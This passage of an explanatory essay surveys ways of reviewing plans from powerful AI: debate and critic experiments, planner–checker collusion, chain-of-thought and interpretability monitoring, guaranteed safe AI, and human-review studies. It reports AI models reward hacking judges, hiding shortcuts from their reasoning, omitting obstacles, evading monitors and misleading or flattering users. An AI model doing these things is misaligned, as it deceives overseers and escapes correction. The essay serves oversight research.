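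Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its objections. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition is worrying for plans, because a judge can check an objection to a program by running the program on a particular input but has no such test for "this sanction will provoke a war".

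Human judges have a harder time when there is nothing they can run to check a claim. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject, and another argued for a false one, with three turns of about 100 words each. People chose the statement they thought was true before the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken view of the subject.

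Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one side and answered the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could be chance. Judges clearly did better with arguments from both sides than from one, but their accuracy after debate was still only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Groups that combined their judgments in a weighted vote did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Judges who had to answer a related question that their debate hadn't covered improved from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which could easily be chance.

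AI judges started with much higher accuracy, and debate had mixed effects on it. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, lone judges gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both solver and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was *r*, the share of verdicts that favoured its solution, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but did not use them in training.

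Without a critic, the solver learned to win the judge over, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and then stayed near the peak. Training on the right answers themselves gave 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The stability is more useful than the extra two points because nobody has an answer key for plans. People training a planner would not know when its accuracy had peaked, so they would not know when to stop.

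The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle flaw. When they didn't let the judge reason before deciding, the critic often invented mistakes, though a rebuttal from the solver partly made up for the weaker judge. They consider it an open question whether these methods work where nobody can verify the answers.

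### Would the checker side with the planner?

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people can't rely on setting AI systems against each other once those systems are intelligent enough. In his example, a planner secretly wants staples and the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. If the checker exposes the planner, people keep control and neither AI gets much of what it wants. So the planner might commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that lets its designs through. The two wouldn't need to communicate if each could predict the other's behavior from its code. People couldn't join the bargain, because they can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence.

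To make a bargain with the planner, the checker has to verify that the planner would keep its word. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences can't do that, so his argument is strongest against using one superintelligence to check another. People could use a checker that is too weak to make such bargains, but in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic no better than the judge made no difference. The best checker would be good at finding flaws in plans but bad at predicting what other AI systems will do, and it is unclear how far those two skills can be separated.

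Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky puts too much weight on what the AI systems have reason to want. In his view, developers can keep training and selecting critics until they find one that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. A critic that quietly helps the planner would lose debates, and training would change it.

Kenton and colleagues ran a small test of this reply in one of their experiments. They told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, then rewarded each for winning as usual. The solver learned to ignore its instructions, and its accuracy reached roughly the same peak as in ordinary debates. The critic kept inventing mistakes, so the judge did worse. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because the systems had only been told to mislead and had no misaligned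 aims. The experiment supports Christiano's claim that competitive training can overcome an instruction to deceive. But a critic with the aim of helping the planner succeed might compete honestly in training and stop when the stakes were high enough.

People can partly test whether an AI critic reports the flaws it finds by putting known flaws into ordinary-looking plans and measuring how often the critic reports them, without telling it which plans are real. This would expose a critic that is lazy or that always helps the planner. The test works less well on a critic that can tell planted flaws from genuine ones, and people can only plant flaws that they understand.

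Several critics would also be harder to win over than one, because any critic that stays honest can point out a flaw for people to confirm. As with screens, though, extra critics help little if they all fail together, as five copies of one model probably would. Using critics from different developers therefore makes sense, although models trained on much the same text may still resemble one another.

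### Reading the planner's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If a planner writes that reviewers are unlikely to notice a certain clause, people can tell that something is wrong without a debate. But the reasoning is informative only if the planner writes down what actually influences it, and training can change whether it does.

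Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning while training it not to take shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results for this small training run, which was not part of any released model. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

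If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often. Google gives this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. People who train a planner should be equally careful, since penalizing it for writing about a dangerous plan may mainly teach it to stop writing about such plans.

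People also can't assume that a new model's reasoning will be as easy to monitor as an old one's. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its chain of thought better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

A final report can also leave out information its readers need. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If a planner failed to mention a missing file, readers might not learn that it never ran an experiment on which its conclusion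 depends. The system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and did better in some tests at getting past monitors that read its reasoning.

### Reading the planner's internal activity

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards safety work that should be useful within 18 months. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team at Google DeepMind made a similar change in 2025.

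One of Lindsey's reasons is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did.

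Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* is one tool for this. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the lens lists concepts that a middle layer represents, whether or not they appear in the answer. It uses a table of how small changes in the layer's activity affect what comes later, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar patterns of activity and gives little or no weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

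If the lens showed "fake" or "tampering" while the reporter said that the diamond was safe, people would have a good reason to stop. Those words wouldn't prove that the model expected tampering, because a model may represent tampering while concluding that there won't be any. The lens also shows only a list of words, which can't clearly convey a concept that people have no word for.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is going well enough that Anthropic has built monitors on it for models in everyday use. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard, so their results can justify investigating a plan but not yet approving it.

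### Questioning a research plan

Suppose a planner recommends a new training method meant to make AI systems honest. The plan comes with code and good results on current models, but the method teaches a model to be honest only when people seem able to check its answers. Reviewers want to know whether a model trained this way would still behave well if it could take over.

Reviewers could ask the planner whether its plan is sound. If it understands the flaw, a direct translator, which reports what the planner knows, would say no. A human simulator would answer as the reviewers would after seeing the same good results, and say yes. Reviewers could train small models with known faults and check the planner's answers about those models, but this only tests cases that people understand, like the first two rows of the table about the diamond.

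An AI critic would first check the code, where it is likely to be very useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several praised the AI for checking the code and finding discrepancies, and one noted a problem the human reviewers had missed. Another thought checking the code was the only thing the AI had done better than people.

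The flaw in this plan isn't in the code, so the critic would have to suggest an experiment that exposes it, such as giving a trained model a task in which its dishonesty seems impossible to detect. Reviewers could run that experiment on a small model and check the result. If the critic only argued that the method might fail on a much more capable AI, reviewers would have to judge the argument, and the experienced researchers in TASTE often disagreed about proposals of that kind.

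The flaw might appear in the planner's reasoning. If it doesn't, how much that should reassure reviewers depends on how often a planner leaves out flaws it has detected. Suppose half of such plans have a flaw that the planner has detected, and take the omission rates from Google's training run, only as an illustration. If the planner omits a detected flaw 11.2 percent of the time, finding no mention of one lowers the chance of such a flaw from 50 to 10 percent. If it omits one 36.4 percent of the time, the chance is still 27 percent.

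All of this assumes that the planner has identified the flaw. If its assessment of its own method is mistaken, then its answers, reasoning and internal activity will all suggest that the plan is sound. A critic could still find the mistake, especially if it was trained on different data or can run its own experiments.

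## Estimating a plan's harm from a model of the world

Reviewers who have questioned a plan thoroughly will probably still have doubts, and they have to decide how much danger to accept. In other dangerous industries, regulators often make developers put a number on the danger. Some AI researchers want the same for AI, so that a plan goes ahead only if

estimated probability of harm < limit set in advance

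In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing can't supply this number for a powerful AI, because testers may never try the input that leads to disaster. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

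### A model, a specification and a verifier

Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically what would happen if people followed the plan. It is separate from the planner's own world model, and ideally people can read and audit it.
- The *safety specification* defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves an upper limit on the chance that the plan violates the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

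One example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, its specification sets a limit on the risk of harmful uses, and its verifier checks whether each sequence's risk is within that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The table gives some of the steps.

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Most ambitious version |
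|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Trying some test cases | A proved limit on the chance of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

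Reviewers would not have to trust the planner or know how it works. As in machine-checked mathematics, a checker of a few hundred lines of code can confirm a proof that an untrusted AI found. The planner also couldn't bargain with the checker, as it might with an AI critic. But reviewers would have to trust the world model and the specification completely, because the proof depends on both.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

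David Dalrymple designed a research programme around this approach at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) explained how the programme was meant to help end the acute risk period. Companies and governments would agree to use superhuman AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only within limits the gatekeeper can verify. They would use the restricted AI to strengthen humanity's defences against rogue AIs until it was safe to release superhuman agents without a gatekeeper.

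Each side would have to want such an agreement, so Dalrymple modelled the choice as a game between two players. He estimated that people in 2024 expected the safe route to take 30 years and to earn only 3 percent of what unrestricted AI would in the meantime. With those expectations, both players would rather race. He hoped that a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent. The game would then become a *stag hunt*, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

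The wait matters far more than the earnings. About 23 percent of the value of unrestricted AI remains under the pessimistic figures, and 54 percent under the hopeful ones. This assumes that AI's benefits arrive evenly over time and that people discount them by 5.33 percent a year, the rate in Dalrymple's model. Cutting the pessimistic wait to 13 years would raise the 23 percent to 52, even with no increase in earnings. The game has only two players, though, so it leaves out any third company that keeps racing.

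The programme started in mid-2024 with plans to fund tools for writing models and checking proofs, a large machine learning effort, and applications in areas such as power grids. In November 2025, Dalrymple dropped the machine learning part. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading models kept exceeding his expectations, and that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine learning work to the tools.

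ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications in physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper does little to protect people from an AI that anyone can run without one. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser.

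In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack, beginning with cybersecurity, and will finish at the end of 2027. By December 2026, ARIA was putting £22 million of the programme's £59 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove widely used software and hardware secure, including projects to contain AI agents and to protect code in millions of Android devices. The programme is now much closer to a plan based on defensive technology than to the agreement Dalrymple originally had in mind.

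### An AI that only estimates

Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft's controls, but probably not for a plan that affects the whole economy. An AI would have to produce most of that model, and people would need a reason to trust the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI for this kind of work, called *Scientist AI*, that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by estimating probabilities from those theories.

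People could use it to veto actions that other AI systems propose. It would estimate the chance that an action causes various kinds of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. To vet a plan, it would average over its theories:

chance of harm = sum, over all theories, of (chance that the theory is true × chance of harm if it is true)

Suppose one theory of how brains work is 99 percent likely to be true, and it implies that a plan for brain emulation has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. A rival theory is 1 percent likely to be true and implies a 20 percent chance. The average, weighted by how likely each theory is, is about 0.2 percent, or 2,000 times the first theory's figure. If the limit were one in a thousand, an AI that used this average would veto the plan, while an AI that used only the more probable theory would approve it.

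Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect honest estimates. The system would learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it, so it could treat the sentence "This scanner is safe" as evidence about its writer, who might be mistaken or trying to sell scanners. It could also make its forecasts for an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist. Otherwise, a forecast that a treaty will collapse might come true by persuading governments to abandon it. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, which should bring it closer to the single best solution to its training task.

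That last argument applies to a system with enough computing power to get close to the ideal. A real neural network would only approximate the right probabilities, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. A plan to end the acute risk period would be a new situation. Someone could also use a very good estimator as a planner, by asking it about millions of plans and keeping the one most likely to achieve some goal.

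The 2025 paper describes a research plan, not a finished system. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, that June to develop it.

### When the model is wrong

A Scientist AI can't average over a theory it never generated, and a verifier can't take account of something the world model leaves out. Either the model is right about everything relevant to the plan's safety, or it isn't. If it is right, the verified limit applies. If it is wrong, the chance of harm could be anything up to 100 percent. So

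chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that a technology plan for brain emulation has at most a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 5 percent chance that the world model has missed a relevant mechanism. For example, it might leave out some slow chemical process that changes an emulated person's judgement after many years of running time. The formula then gives

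0.000001 + 0.05 = 0.050001

or just over 5 percent. Improving the proof hardly changes this.

| Verified limit | Chance that the model misses something relevant | Limit on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5% | 5.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 5% | 5.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |
| 1 in a thousand | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The plan in the last row has a verified limit a million times worse than the plan in the second row, but a much better overall limit.

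Five percent is an upper limit, because many missing mechanisms would do no harm. But even if only one in ten caused a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times the verified figure. Nobody can prove the 5 percent figure, so experts would have to estimate it, perhaps from how often models in similar fields have missed something important.

The estimate could also be much too low for a plan that a powerful planner has found. A planner that looks for plans the verifier will accept may find ones that pass because the model is wrong, just as the highest-scoring plan is often one that the scorer overrated. Attackers already look for gaps like this, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading one row can change the data in the next,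 which a proof about the software doesn't cover.

Errors also build up over time. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, so a plan that is safe according to the model is really safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1 percent and each step lasts a week, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 95 percent after a year but only 59 percent after ten years, and a treaty may need to last for decades. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest guaranteeing safety for a limited period, watching for observations that contradict the model, and having a safe backup ready. This suits a power grid, which can switch to a simpler controller, but it doesn't help once someone has published the design of a brain scanner, because the design can't be withdrawn.

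### Size, harm and people

Critics doubt that anyone could check a realistic model of the world. A model with only 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. A verifier that examined them one at a time would run out of time before reaching them all. It could group similar states, but the result would then depend on how well it grouped them.

Defenders reply that a verifier can group states and still calculate a valid upper limit on the risk if it assumes the worst about each group. For example, if the chance of an accident is between 0.1 and 2 percent for the states in one group, the verifier uses 2 percent for all of them. This can work even for infinitely many states, but the limit may be too high for anyone to approve the plan. Leaving a plan unused is a much better failure than approving a dangerous one, but it does not end the acute risk period.

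Another answer, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well. This is reasonable for an AI that seizes power deliberately, but people might not be able to read its model. A plan can also cause a catastrophe by accident, even if the AI that made it predicts the world poorly.

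Writing the specification is a separate difficulty, because it requires a mathematical definition of harm. One rule considered in Dalrymple's programme would limit the chance that an AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. That rule is sensible for a power grid, but for brain emulation people would also have to decide whether it harms an emulated person to pause them for a year, or to delete one of two identical copies. If they left such questions out and prohibited only mass death, a plan could satisfy the specification and still cause some other terrible harm.

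Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal definition of what the AI should do, and that AI systems can help by criticizing drafts and finding cases where two definitions conflict. The first point is less persuasive than the second, because a committee that reads a plan and finds it repugnant can reject it without a formal definition.

People are probably the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to understand, and point out that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without saying how likely each action is, and requiring the plan to be safe in every case.

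Proving a plan safe whatever people choose to do works well when their choices can't do much damage. A car can keep a safe distance whatever the driver in front does. But if the model of a treaty plan allows any leader to respond to an inspection by launching missiles, no treaty with inspections can be proved safe. If the modellers rule that response out, the proof depends on their judgement of the leader, and diplomats would have relied on that kind of judgement anyway.

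Some critics worry about an AI that wins people over with persuasive but wrong arguments, and they doubt that anyone could define this formally. A vague model of people has a safety advantage here, because a search can't work out which words would manipulate people if the world model it relies on has no details of how they respond to words. But someone could add those details later, and the same tools would then help to find manipulative plans.

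### Narrow domains

Guaranteed safe AI can be useful without a model of the whole world. Dalrymple looked for applications where scientists already understand the subject and can measure what matters, and where small initial differences don't completely change the outcome. Supply chains and clinical trials may meet these criteria, but relations between nuclear powers don't.

Some evidence already suggests that proofs can hold up in practice. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. Such proofs used to take so much work that few organizations attempted them for large systems, but AI may now greatly reduce that work.

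Several narrow guarantees would help with a larger plan. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area, after a set time or on a remote command. Reviewers of a treaty plan could ask for proofs about such chips and use their own judgement for the rest of the plan. Rival governments could check these proofs without trusting each other, much as nuclear treaties have depended on each side being able to verify the other's actions. The proofs would apply only to chips of that design, so inspectors would still have to look for data centres that use other chips.

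## How people review AI recommendations in practice

However people screen, question or model a plan, somebody still has to read the results and decide. Researchers have studied people who approve AI-written plans, computer commands, code and military targets. These studies mainly show how often people miss problems they could have caught. None of them tests a plan beyond the reviewers' understanding.

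### Approving a plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the experiment most like the proposal, though it was small and covered only everyday tasks. In it, 248 people recruited online used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, correct the steps during execution, do both, or do neither. Three of the original plans were correct and three had faults.

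The table shows how many of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each plan to give the correct outcome. The last column shows how often the assistant got the correct outcome when nobody could intervene.

| Task | Quality of plan (out of 5) | People who trusted it | Right result without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 84% | 78% |
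| Book a TV repair | 3 | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the faulty plans and the correct plans equally often, 87 percent of the time. Some of the trust in the faulty plans was reasonable, since the faulty credit card plan usually worked. But the faulty currency plan never did. It put two transactions into one step, and the assistant skipped one of them because it could perform only one action per step, a rule the tutorial had explained.

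The trip to Japan went wrong for a different reason. The plan was fine, but while carrying it out the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could correct individual steps, the success rate rose from about 5 to 22 percent. Approving a plan gives little protection against bad choices the AI makes later.

Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 percent, but people also damaged correct plans, and average quality fell slightly. Participants earned about £4 for half an hour, plus 5p for each good plan or correct result, and no real money was at risk. Reviewers of a treaty plan would surely try harder, but they would also face a much more capable planner and a much more difficult plan.

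People who use AI for their own work seem to review plans more critically than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action, such as running a command. However, users may reject a plan just because they want a different feature, and the figures don't include how many faulty plans they approved.

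### Approving one command after another

People could approve 97 percent of requests and still be reviewing them carefully, if 97 percent of the requests were safe. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. A classifier that Anthropic had built to replace these permission requests blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

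The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline "approval fatigue".

The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so human review and the classifier together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone.

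Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Developers of a command classifier know many examples of dangerous commands, such as deleting a database, whereas nobody has a comparable collection of plans for ending the acute risk period. But the fatigue matters for any plan that requires people to approve thousands of steps.

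### When reviewers can't keep up

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer, measured by the number of code changes the company accepted, roughly doubled.

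The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each person had about twice as many to check. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

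Even so, the share of changes that undid an earlier one, called reverts, declined slightly. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem and can still undo it:

reverts = faulty changes × share that people notice × share of those that they undo

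Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and developers notice and revert 40 percent of them, or 20 changes. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 100, but busier reviewers and users notice only 20 percent of them, developers still revert 20. The revert rate would look stable even though undetected faults had risen from 30 to 80.

For a plan that nobody can undo, the last factor in the formula is zero. No one can revert a war, so the record would show no reverts whether the plan was harmless or catastrophic. A software company can also survive a few bad changes in every thousand, while a single bad plan of this kind could be catastrophic.

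### Accepting a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer who has to write a long report to reject a plan, but only sign a form to approve it, is similarly tempted to let a flawed plan through.

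*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, and the few studies that did find it in such experts had much weaker evidence. This is encouraging for the parts of a plan that have experts, such as chip inspection or diplomacy, but nobody has experience judging a whole plan to end an acute risk period.

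People can also be too suspicious of AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. One group followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of cases, and the other did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice.

### Seconds for each target

Military targeting involves much higher stakes, but the evidence about how people review AI recommendations there comes from journalism and official statements. In 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza on how closely they resembled a militant. According to Fortune (2024), they said that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people at one point, that the army knew the system was only 90 percent accurate, and that they spent seconds on each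 target, mostly confirming that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify their accounts. One source told the magazine +972, as quoted in The Conversation, that he "would invest 20 seconds for each target".

The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts", The Washington Times (2024) reported. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful.

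If the officers' account is right, the length of the list helps explain why the checks were short. One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 37,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work, at an hour each. If a tenth of the names were wrong, reviewers would have about 3,700 mistakes to find. An analysis from RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that the hurried checks reported in Gaza probably resulted from automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

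The United States used AI to help select targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about one every four minutes, but it doesn't show how long each review took, because many officers can review targets at the same time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision and that AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, according to RTÉ. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

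On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps didn't show it had become a school. The assessment also found that the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. An officer who checked the target against the same outdated maps would have found nothing wrong, so people reviewing a plan need information that the planner didn't use or supply.

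### Arguing with the planner

An AI planner may also argue for its plan, and training it on human approval rewards it for arguing well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change the political views of 76,977 British adults in conversations averaging nine minutes. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting the argument to the individual made much less difference.

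The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move people's views by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, with 29.7 percent of claims inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 9.4 points and 16.0 percent.

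The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims a model made mattered most, so a reviewer would have the most to check when the planner was most convincing.

AI can now persuade people in writing better than experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and how much listeners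 felt their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05.

Among the people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline comes too late if people have already carried out an irreversible plan, which is a good reason to make them wait and decide again before they do.

People may be harder for an AI to influence covertly than openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these participants' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36. The main obstacle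 was a lack of opportunity, as 40 percent of the people with the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income. People reviewing an AI's plan would discuss it with the AI directly, so the larger figure is probably more relevant.

Political opinions often have no right answer, so changing one isn't necessarily a mistake. These experiments therefore don't measure how often AI persuades people to approve something bad. A study of 72 business consultants comes somewhat closer. They used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's brands to invest in. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that when the consultants questioned GPT-4's answers, it produced more statistics to support them. When they pressed further, it apologized and flattered them but kept its conclusion. Newer models may behave differently, but an AI planner can clearly respond to questions about its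 plan by arguing further for it.

### What improves review

Some of the best evidence supports limiting how the planner argues. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues randomly assigned some people to an AI limited to messages of about 50 words, written at the speed of a human debater, instead of nearly 300 words at once. These limits reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points and left it no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Reviewers might therefore ask for a brief case first and details afterwards.

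Making it easy to object should also help, judging by the experiment with 2,784 people. Asking for fewer decisions should help as well, although the evidence for that is weaker. Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single actions, but plans and actions differ in many ways, and users were not randomly assigned to review one or the other.

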